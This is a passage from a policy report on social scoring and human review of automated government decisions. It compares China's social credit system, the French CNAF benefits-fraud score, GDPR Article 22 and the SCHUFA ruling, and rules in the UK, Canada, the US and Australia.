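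AI developers also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and name social scoring as an example without defining it. Read literally, this would rule out many ordinary credit checks. Anthropic's usage policy from September 2025 describes social scoring more narrowly, as scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. Under the EU's rule, notifying people would not make an otherwise illegal score legal. The companies enforce these policies themselves, as contract terms, and neither limits its ban to harmful treatment that is out of context or disproportionate.

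Only the EU and Texas give a test that an outsider could apply to a particular system, and the EU's test is stricter for anyone who wants to use a score.

### What China's social credit system is

The Chinese word *xinyong* can mean both financial credit and general trustworthiness, and the government has used it in both senses. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a planning outline for building a social credit system by 2020. The outline cited food safety scandals, commercial fraud, tax evasion and academic misconduct as problems, and called for better records on government bodies, companies, courts and individuals. It did not propose a single score for each citizen.

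Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law at Leiden University, concluded in 2018 that China's social credit system was better understood as a collection of initiatives with a similar logic than as a single integrated tool for social control. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the German think tank MERICS, also found that it was fragmented, often low-tech and aimed mainly at companies.

Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published a blacklist of judgment defaulters, people and companies that a court considers able but unwilling to obey its ruling. Typical cases involve hiding assets or refusing to pay a debt. *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a guide by the marketing agency ChoZan, describes restrictions on luxury travel, premium services and expensive purchases that last until the listed party pays. Under the court's rules, defaulters cannot fly, take the faster trains,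 stay in starred hotels, buy property or send their children to expensive private schools. According to the government, the system had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by the end of 2018.

Every company in China has an 18-digit code under which agencies file its licences, penalties and other records. A serious offence, such as evading tax or selling unsafe food, can put a company on a blacklist that other agencies also enforce. The consequences under the latest central guidelines include losing access to government funds and tax incentives, and losing the right to issue securities (Interesse, *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*).

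Banks use some of the same records to decide whom to lend to. China's State Council reported officials as saying that, by February 2025, banks had lent 37.3 trillion yuan (about 5.2 trillion US dollars) through a national platform that gives them credit information on small firms. Financial credit information is a large part of what Chinese officials now mean by social credit, but it gets far less attention abroad than the travel bans.

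**Local points schemes** come closest to the popular picture of social credit. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, started each adult resident with 1,000 points and graded people from AAA down to D. They might lose five points for a traffic offence and gain 30 for a city award. People with high grades got cheaper heating, bicycle hire without a deposit and better terms on loans. The central government named Rongcheng one of its first twelve model cities for social credit, but it did not extend the city's points scheme to the whole country.

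China's central government later restricted local social credit schemes. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates social credit, said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. In December 2020 the State Council told agencies that they needed a basis in law or central policy before recording conduct as untrustworthy or punishing people for it. These instructions are evidence that central officials knew some local governments had gone too far.

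### The 2022 draft law and what has happened since

In November 2022 the NDRC published a draft law to consolidate the scattered rules. It mostly restated existing practice and did not create a national score for individuals. According to NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, China had not enacted it as of January 2026, so the system still runs largely on policy documents, ministry rules and local regulations.

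The most important recent document is a guideline that the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council issued in March 2025. It contains 23 measures and, according to the State Council's summary, calls for a system that covers "all types of entities" under unified rules. This means common rules and records for companies, public bodies, social organisations and individuals, not a universal score. The stated aims are a unified national market and fair competition.

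The changes in 2026 are mainly about companies. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) sets out a framework for evaluating corporate credit. According to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), the framework combines public credit evaluation with assessment by the market, partly to help small firms borrow. LexisNexis' *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) says these two kinds of evaluation should gradually form a unified system. Any move towards a single national rating is therefore in the part of social credit that rates businesses.

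The NDRC has also made it easier to have negative entries removed from the records. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that companies can apply for removal under "credit repair" measures in force since 1 April 2026.

### Where the single score came from, and the real criticisms

The story of one national score seems to combine several separate things. Rongcheng and other cities gave residents points. Ant, the financial company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, ran a private score called Sesame Credit, which went from 350 to 950 and gave some users perks such as rentals without deposits. Courts also stopped people from boarding planes, but the travel bans came from court orders and other blacklists, not from low scores. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who translates Chinese legal documents, has spent years correcting the mistaken belief that the government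 scores everyone and bans people with low scores from flying.

China's social credit system can still cause harm. A defaulter barred from flying may find it harder to earn the money she owes. Courts publish defaulters' names, and some have displayed their photographs on public screens. The restriction on private schools falls partly on defaulters' children, who have done nothing wrong. Authorities can also use the list against critics. In 2017, the journalist Liu Hu found that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case.

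A broader criticism is of the principle behind the blacklists, that anyone who breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere. A 2016 policy document on judgment defaulters set this as an aim. Under this principle, several agencies may punish a person or company for one offence, sometimes with measures that have little to do with it. The EU's unrelated-context test addresses the same problem.

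Many Chinese citizens nevertheless approve of social credit systems. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 internet users in 2018 and found that 80 per cent approved and 1 per cent disapproved. However, people in an authoritarian country may be reluctant to criticise a government project. In a later experiment, Kostka and two colleagues also found that support fell among Chinese students who learned that the authorities could use the system for repression.

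### The EU test applied to four systems

The AI Act applies to China's social credit systems only where a system or its output enters the EU, but they still help show what the Act's ban on social scoring does and does not cover.

The court blacklist would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(c), even though its penalties are the harshest of the four. The social scoring ban regulates AI, and the blacklist needs almost none. A judge or court official decides that someone has defied a judgment, and the airline's software only looks up the name. A label such as "defaulter" might count as a score, but no AI system produces it. The flight ban also has an understandable connection to the debt, since the money for the ticket could go to the creditor. An EU country that copied the list might well violate other rules, including those on human rights and data protection.

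Rongcheng's original points scheme closely matches the European Commission's imaginary municipality. It tracked residents' conduct over time, combined traffic offences with volunteering, and let the total affect their heating bills. Whether it would be illegal under the AI Act depends on the software. If officials just add and subtract points from a fixed table, the ban probably would not apply, because the Act does not generally treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. If the city used a model to infer from the same records who was trustworthy, the ban would very likely apply. Limiting the scheme to rewards, as the NDRC wanted, would help but might not be enough, because the Commission holds that rewards can disadvantage those who miss out.

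An ordinary credit score evaluates people over time, often with AI, and a low score can prevent someone from getting a mortgage. But a lender that uses income, debts and repayment history to decide whether to lend is using the data in the context it came from. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore counts creditworthiness assessments among the practices outside the ban on social scoring if they serve a clearly defined purpose. The lender loses this protection if it uses unrelated personal characteristics. An agency that buys the score and uses it for another purpose could also breach the ban, which the Commission applies even when a different organisation produced the score.

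The French family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), is the hardest of the four, and its case is a real one.

### The French family-benefits score

CNAF's local offices pay more than €108 billion a year to 13.8 million households. Every month, its software gives households a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated risk of overpayment. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* reports that the software looks for overpayments likely to exceed €600 over six months, and that a human controller then decides whether to start a check.

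The agency stresses that fewer than 1 per cent of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 used the score. That could still be up to 315,000 checks, and they may be among the more intrusive. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* notes that a check can involve home visits, demands for personal documents, questions to neighbours and suspended payments.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, spent years trying to find out what raises the score. Its legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, says in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that CNAF refused to release the source code, arguing that this would help fraudsters. In December 2022, the French commission on access to official documents decided that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to hand over older ones. The association ran simulations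 with the versions it received, which dated from 2011 and 2014 and had some criteria blacked out. It found that having a low income or receiving the disabled adults' allowance raised a household's score, and that the score rose as signs of hardship accumulated.

In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026. They object to the surveillance of claimants and to discrimination. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), CNAF acknowledged in a 2025 study that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. The Defender of Rights, an independent French authority, supported the organisations in an unpublished opinion that journalists have seen. It considered that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". This means that an apparently neutral rule appears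 to put a protected group at a disadvantage, so the agency has to justify it.

CNAF replaced its 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new model's source code. It says it left out nationality, sex and exact address. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that CNAF also considered using receipt of the disabled adults' allowance but dropped it because it did not predict overpayments well enough. People still get higher scores if they receive the RSA (France's minimum income benefit) or the *prime d'activité* (a supplement for low-paid workers). CNAF argues that mistakes are more common with these benefits because they depend on income that claimants declare every three months. La Quadrature du Net replies that the agency still targets people on low incomes, and that outsiders cannot check the model for bias without the training data,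 which CNAF has not released.

Under the EU's test, both models evaluate people over time by their characteristics, and both lead to extra checks, which the European Commission counts as unfavourable treatment. Whether they are AI systems is somewhat debatable, but they do derive their weights from past cases. The controller who decides on each check does not change the analysis much, because the score has already selected the files. In notes published by CNAF, a working group of its ethics committee nonetheless calls human intervention and discretion in using the tool a central question and warns of a high risk of litigation.

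The new model probably would not be banned for using data from unrelated contexts, because it mostly uses benefit data to check benefits. The Commission expressly allows this if the data are relevant and lawfully collected. The agency's position would be weaker if the model used the kind of data described in the Commission's example of a banned practice involving household allowances. A footnote to that example on comparable national systems ends with a stray fragment of CNAF's name, so the Commission may have had the agency in mind.

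It is harder to decide whether the treatment is unjustified. CNAF's explanation is reasonable up to a point, since a benefit that changes every three months gives people more chances to make mistakes. Since March 2025, however, the quarterly declarations for both benefits have come with the income already filled in. This should prevent many of those mistakes and may make the explanation less convincing. CNAF currently scores the periods before and after this change separately and plans to stop doing so in 2027. If receiving the RSA still raises the score after that, the agency will need a better justification than mistakes on the old forms.

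The claimants could also win without proving that the score is social scoring, because discrimination and data protection law don't depend on the AI Act's definition. They have asked the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation would apply across the EU. In January 2026, La Quadrature du Net announced that the claimants expected a public hearing that spring. The court does not appear to have published a ruling since.

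## What the law requires of the person who approves

Laws on automated decisions impose three separate duties, and people often call all of them "human oversight". An agency may have to get an official's approval before a decision takes effect. It may have to give someone the power to override a particular output or stop the system. Or it may have to offer a review when the person affected asks for one.

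Approval covers everyone whose case goes through the system. A power to intervene helps a claimant only if an official uses it in her case, and an official who monitors thousands of cases may rarely use it. Review on request helps only those who ask. Suppose software wrongly refuses 200 claims a month and a quarter of those claimants request a review. Even perfect reviewers would not see the other 150 claims.

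Few general laws require a person to approve an automated decision. EU, UK and US rules mostly require that a person be able to intervene, or that someone review the decision on request. Canada's federal government is the main exception.

### The EU's rule against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a benefit.

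The wording suggests that people have to invoke the right themselves, but the Court of Justice of the European Union reads Article 22 as a prohibition. An organisation breaks it by making the decision, whether or not anyone objects. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
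- The person has explicitly consented.

Public bodies mostly need the second exception, because they rarely make benefit or visa decisions under a contract, and someone who needs a benefit to pay her rent is hardly free to refuse consent. In Germany, for example, the legislature has let authorities issue fully automated decisions since 2017, under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement.

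Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention on request, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which Article 22 does not list. A recital includes human intervention among the suitable safeguards, but recitals do not bind as articles do. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

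The GDPR does not cover police investigations of crime. A separate law enforcement directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have adverse legal or other significant effects, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

None of this requires an official to approve decisions, but an agency without a suitable law has a strong reason to involve one, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities wrote that the official's oversight must be more than a token gesture. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An official who sees only a name and a recommendation would fail this test, as would one who needs a manager's permission to disagree.

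Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply once an official is meaningfully involved in the decision. A claimant whose case an official examined for five minutes may therefore have no right to a review under Article 22, while someone whose case software decided alone under the contract exception does. Public bodies usually have appeal procedures that provide a review in such cases, but those come from administrative law.

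### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice narrowed this way of avoiding Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a bank negative information about a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used the data. SCHUFA disclosed the applicant's score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

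The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court was mainly concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In a later Austrian case, C-203/22, the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

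The ruling matters for human approval because a person at the bank may well have signed the refusal. If a welfare agency buys fraud scores from a contractor and its case handlers refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the score itself is probably a decision under Article 22, even if a handler signs each refusal.

The law is less clear when an agency produces the score itself. The gap that worried the Court is smaller, since the agency holds both the score and the file and is responsible for both. But the Court interpreted "decision" broadly, and nothing in its reasoning obviously limits that reading to scores from outside suppliers. If the agency's handlers follow the score without examining the claim, the result is much the same under the 2018 guidelines, because the handlers' involvement is only a token gesture.

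"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. If an agency's officials agree with the software 98 per cent of the time, the system might be very accurate or the officials might be very passive. To tell which, a court would have to look at what the officials read, how long they took and what happened when they disagreed.

Selection for a check is a harder case. Most of DWP's Universal Credit reviews found nothing wrong, so the staff who decided those claims evidently did not draw strongly on the selection. Under EU law, the selection could still be an automated decision if the check affects people significantly enough. Suspending a payment very likely does, at least if the suspension lasts more than a few days, while requiring an extra form probably does not.

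### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The data protection part of the package has not become law, although the part that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules has. The new text would permit solely automated decisions where one of the three existing grounds applies, instead of stating a right and then its exceptions. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

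AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, also objected to abandoning a ban with limited exceptions. Its policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), argued in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that if the necessity test depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can justify automation simply because its business model relies on it.

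The change would matter less for public bodies than the dispute suggests. They could rarely rely on a contract, so they would still need a law that authorises the automated decision. The greater danger to claimants is probably that a national parliament might find it easier to authorise automated refusals once the EU had stopped treating them as something to avoid in principle.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the rewrite in the first draft of its position in February 2026. According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, the draft removed the plan to allow fully automated decisions in certain circumstances. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. In June the country chairing the Council circulated *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a list of 17 measures on data protection and cookies, none of which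 concerned Article 22.

The member states agreed their position, document ST 14756/2026, on 21 October 2026, and it appears to leave Article 22 unchanged. The evidence is indirect. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's note, both describe amendments but mention no change to Article 22. The June list cannot confirm this, because the text changed afterwards. In June the chair had decided against a separate article on using personal data for AI, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, from the campaign group noyb, that the October text contains one.

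White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that the European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can start. Parliament had not done so by late October. According to noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that EU leaders had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which leaves little time. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply unchanged.

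### Oversight of high-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. For government systems, the deployer is usually the agency. These duties will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

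- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

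The list describes what overseers must be able to do, and almost all of it concerns the power to intervene. The list does not require them to look at every case. A provider could probably satisfy Article 14 with software that decides claims by itself while a trained official watches for anomalies and can stop the software, if that arrangement suits the risks. The GDPR would then limit how the agency could use the software.

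The provision on automation bias is unusual because it puts a finding from psychology into a statute. But it only requires the provider to make it possible for people to stay aware of the bias. The provider may have met this requirement even if an official reads a warning about automation bias and then approves every recommendation.

Article 26 puts more of the burden on the agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which lets an investigator find out later what the official saw.

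The Act does not define competence, authority or support. Authority ought to mean that a caseworker can reject a recommendation without risking a reprimand for slowing the office down. An official with a quota of 100 cases a day seems to lack the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time per case. Each member state also decides how far regulators can fine public authorities, so a welfare office may be fined less than a company for the same breach.

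Article 86 of the Act gives people who are refused something a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The explanation can help with an appeal, but the Act does not provide for a review, so the right to appeal has to come from other law.

### Two people for a biometric match

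The AI Act requires approval in advance for one kind of high-risk use, remote biometric identification. This means comparing someone's face or another physical feature with a database to find out who they are, usually without their active involvement. The rule does not cover verification, such as checking that a traveller matches her own passport.

Under Article 14(5), the agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to a recital, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough to record the two checks in the system's logs.

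The word "separately" matters because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false match 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If the second always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Even checkers who work separately are not fully independent, because a photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

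The exceptions cover many of the government's main uses of the technology. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, two people do not have to check the match if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. When the police search recorded images, Article 26 still forbids any decision with adverse legal effects that is based solely on the system's output. At least one person therefore has to exercise some judgement, but the police may not need a second.

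### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation no longer needs one of the three special exceptions to make a significant decision solely by automated means, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It may rely on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data except a new one called recognised legitimate interests.

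In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties provide for review on request, after the decision as well as before it. The reform therefore moves the UK from something close to requiring human approval towards a system in which people have to complain to get a human review.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without a new Act.

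The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained the idea in guidance on AI that predates the Act. Reviewers must not apply recommendations routinely. They need real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh and interpret the recommendation, considering all available data and other relevant factors. The guidance closely follows the European guidelines of 2018.

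Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which is older than the data protection rules, goes further than they do by letting a computer make benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it. DWP's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the cases its new model selects therefore appears to be a policy and not a legal requirement, and the department could change it without asking Parliament. The stricter rule on sensitive data might restrict automated decisions on disability benefits, since they depend on health information. But the rule has an exception for decisions that the law authorises and that serve a substantial public interest, and DWP could plausibly claim it.

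DWP's handling of Universal Credit advances would do fairly well under the new rules, because the department hides the score from caseworkers, so they cannot defer to it. The pause itself is automatic, however. DWP can argue that a short delay has no significant effect on most people, but that argument is weaker for a household that waits two weeks without food money.

### Canada: a person decides at the upper two levels

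Canada's federal government comes closest to a general requirement for human approval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023, lets systems at Levels I and II make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the department must build specific points for human intervention into the process, and a human must make the final decision.

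The rule is clear, but it depends on the questionnaire score that sets the level. In the earlier example of a tool that ranks applications for unemployment support, four mitigation points made the difference between Level II and Level III. The department awards these points itself, so its own scoring determines whether a person has to make every final decision.

The directive uses training and explanation to encourage careful decisions, but it does not define how carefully the person must decide and has no equivalent of "meaningful" involvement. Staff need documentation on the system at Level II, must complete courses at Level III, and must repeat them at Level IV, where the department must also verify that they did. At the higher levels, a client who is denied a benefit must receive a plain-language explanation with the decision. An official who has to explain a refusal properly will find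 it harder to sign without reading the file, although software could also draft the explanation.

The directive also requires approval of the system itself. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve a Level III system before it starts operating. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. They approve the system once, as a whole, and do not review individual cases. Canada requires both kinds of approval at these levels, so the official who decides individual cases is not the only safeguard.

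On review, departments must tell clients about any recourse that is available to them. The directive does not create a new right of appeal.

### The United States: oversight and appeals

US federal agencies have no general duty to have a person approve each decision that high-impact AI influences. Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires them to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use, but lets them decide what is suitable. The AI must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. Operators need periodic training on the particular system so that they can interpret its output and act on it.

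The duty to provide a review is more definite. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". Agencies can use their existing appeals process, and should not unnecessarily burden the people who use it.

The Biden administration's memorandum, which this one replaced, came closer to requiring human approval. Agencies had to identify the decisions in which AI could not act without additional human oversight, and let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable. The current memorandum drops both duties and mentions opting out only for pilots.

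A chief AI officer can waive any remaining requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. Agencies normally have to publish a summary, so outsiders can see at least how many waivers there are.

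A person who never gets the review cannot rely on the memorandum in court because, as Vought notes, it creates no rights or obligations for the public. She has to rely on other law, which is stronger in some areas. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires officials to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Recipients have to request the hearing, but it protects them much better than an appeal several months later because it comes before the harm.

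New York State's legislature tried to impose a stricter rule on state agencies. The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act became law in December 2024. As passed, it barred agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance, or in functions that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare, without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change a decision it recommended or made.

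The words "recommended or made" show that this was mainly a power to intervene, since an agency could let software make a decision first and have a reviewer change it afterwards. Amendments that the governor had negotiated with the legislature soon followed, in early 2025. They seem to have removed the general duty of human review and left mainly an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of automated hiring tools. Descriptions of New York as requiring human review of agency decisions may therefore be out of date.

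### Australia: from separate statutes to a framework

Australia's federal government announced a framework for automated decision-making in July 2026, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework follows the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. In 2023 the commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It wanted people to have a clear path to review and plain-language notices about automated decisions, and it wanted independent experts to be able to examine the business rules and algorithms.

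If the government closely follows the commission's recommendation on automated decisions, Australians will get review on request and more transparency, but not a general right to a human decision. The commission did not recommend that an official approve each automated decision.

Until now the rules have varied from one statute to another. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for instance, the head of the department can arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats a program's decision as the department head's own. Benefit recipients can therefore challenge it as they would an official's decision, first inside the department and then before a tribunal. From 10 December 2026, bodies covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, including decisions in which software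 does something substantially and directly related to the outcome. This will help people find out that software was involved, which they need to know before they can complain about it.

### The three duties side by side

| Rule | Approval before the decision | Power to intervene | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not required, but without an exception a person must be meaningfully involved | That person must be able to change the decision | Yes under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise as the authorising law provides |
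| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Yes, including power to override and stop | No, but a right to an explanation |
| UK data protection law | Not required for most decisions; stricter for sensitive data | Needed for involvement to count as meaningful | Yes, for solely automated significant decisions |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at Levels III and IV | Yes, at specific points at Levels III and IV | Existing recourse only |
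| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes, in a form "suitable" for the use | Yes, when appropriate |
| New York's LOADinG Act, as passed in 2024 | Not for every decision | Yes | No separate right |
| Australian social security law | No | The department can revise decisions | Yes |

The first column, which covers a person approving each decision, has the fewest firm requirements, even though this is probably what most people imagine when a minister promises human oversight. Legally, a government can keep that promise by setting up an appeals office instead.

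The safeguards in the columns are also less interchangeable than lawmakers sometimes assume. A good appeals process does little for someone who has left the country after a visa refusal, and a power to stop the system is not much use to a single claimant whose case looks normal on a dashboard. Approval can help both people if the official has enough information and time to notice the problem.

### Human-review clauses in developers' policies

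An agency that builds a tool on a commercial AI model must also follow the developer's usage policy, and some of these policies come closer than the legislation to requiring human approval.

OpenAI's policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include essential government services, migration and law enforcement, so the rule would cover most of the systems discussed here. OpenAI does not specify when the review must happen or what the reviewer must do. A welfare agency could argue that an appeals process satisfies the rule, though the more natural reading is that a person looks at the decision before it takes effect.

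Anthropic's policy is more precise about timing. In high-risk areas such as law, health care, insurance and housing, it requires a qualified professional to review the content or decision before the customer makes it final. Such a review is approval in the strict sense. The policy's list of high-risk areas does not name public benefits, and the requirement applies to consumer-facing uses, so it is uncertain whether the policy would cover a tool that only caseworkers see.

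Google's policy on generative AI, updated in December 2024, forbids making automated decisions without "human supervision" if they have a material detrimental effect on individual rights in areas such as social welfare. Supervision could mean either approving each case or having the power to intervene, and the policy does not specify which.

The developers can suspend a customer who breaks these rules, but they seldom see what a government office does with their model's output. Agencies may also negotiate their own terms. The claimant is not a party to the contract and will usually not know which company's model the agency used.

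## The case for requiring human approval

Supporters of human approval make at least five arguments. Often only an official has the legal power to decide. Rules cannot foresee every case. The state owes people a fair procedure, and it also owes them respect. Finally, someone has to answer for the result.

If officials rarely notice when the software is wrong, the arguments from discretion and due process give little reason to involve them, but the arguments from legal authority, respect and accountability still give some. Several of these arguments go back to the 1970s, when French legislators first wrote a rule against purely automated decisions.

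### From the French law of 1978 to the EU directive of 1995

In early 1974 the French press and public reacted strongly to several plans for government computing. One was SAFARI, a project to use a single identifier for each person across all public files, according to the *Rapport Tricot* (1975), an official commission's report on computing and civil liberties. Parliament passed a data protection law in December 1977, and the president signed it in January 1978.

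The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricts automated profiling in decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. A court may not base such a decision, even in part, on automated processing that defines someone's profile or personality. A public body or private company may use that processing, but not as the sole basis. The text also gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

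Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, quotes a parliamentary report by the senator Jacques Thyraud, who had noticed the use of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". He also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law. But he conceded that human decisions could also be wrong, so he was not arguing that officials are more accurate than computers.

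Few other countries adopted such a rule until the EU took it up. The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, in 1990, followed the French wording closely and had no exceptions. The European Parliament wanted exceptions for contracts and for people who consented. In 1992 the Commission accepted a contract exception with safeguards but rejected one for consent, because someone looking for a job is not on equal terms with an employer.

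The explanatory notes in the European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) warn that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate his own responsibilities.

This worry is an odd basis for a rule about decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing. An official who defers too much is already involved, so requiring an official's involvement would not help. The Commission may have seen this problem, because its notes describe the prohibited conduct as "strict application by the user" of the system's results. On that reading, an official who simply applies the output does not make the decision lawful. The idea behind today's standard of meaningful human involvement was therefore present in 1992.

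The notes also give examples. An employer could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A cash machine could refuse a customer who had reached her credit limit, because that does not judge her personality. A lender could approve loans automatically, but after a negative score it had to protect the applicant's interests, for instance by delaying its answer until someone had done a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. DWP handles Universal Credit advances similarly.

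According to the notes, the amount of human judgement should be proportional to the danger to the individual. Neither the draft article nor the final directive had such a scale. Canada's four levels come closer to the idea.

Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions with legal or other significant effects, where the processing was meant to evaluate such things as a person's work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. It had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, both with safeguards. Article 22 of the GDPR has since replaced Article 15 and includes an exception for consent, which the Commission refused in 1992.

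### Legal authority and the Pintarich case

An agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and statutes usually give decision-making power to an office holder. Many also require that person to be "satisfied" of something before deciding. If software issues a refusal by itself and no statute allows this, nobody with the power to refuse has done so.

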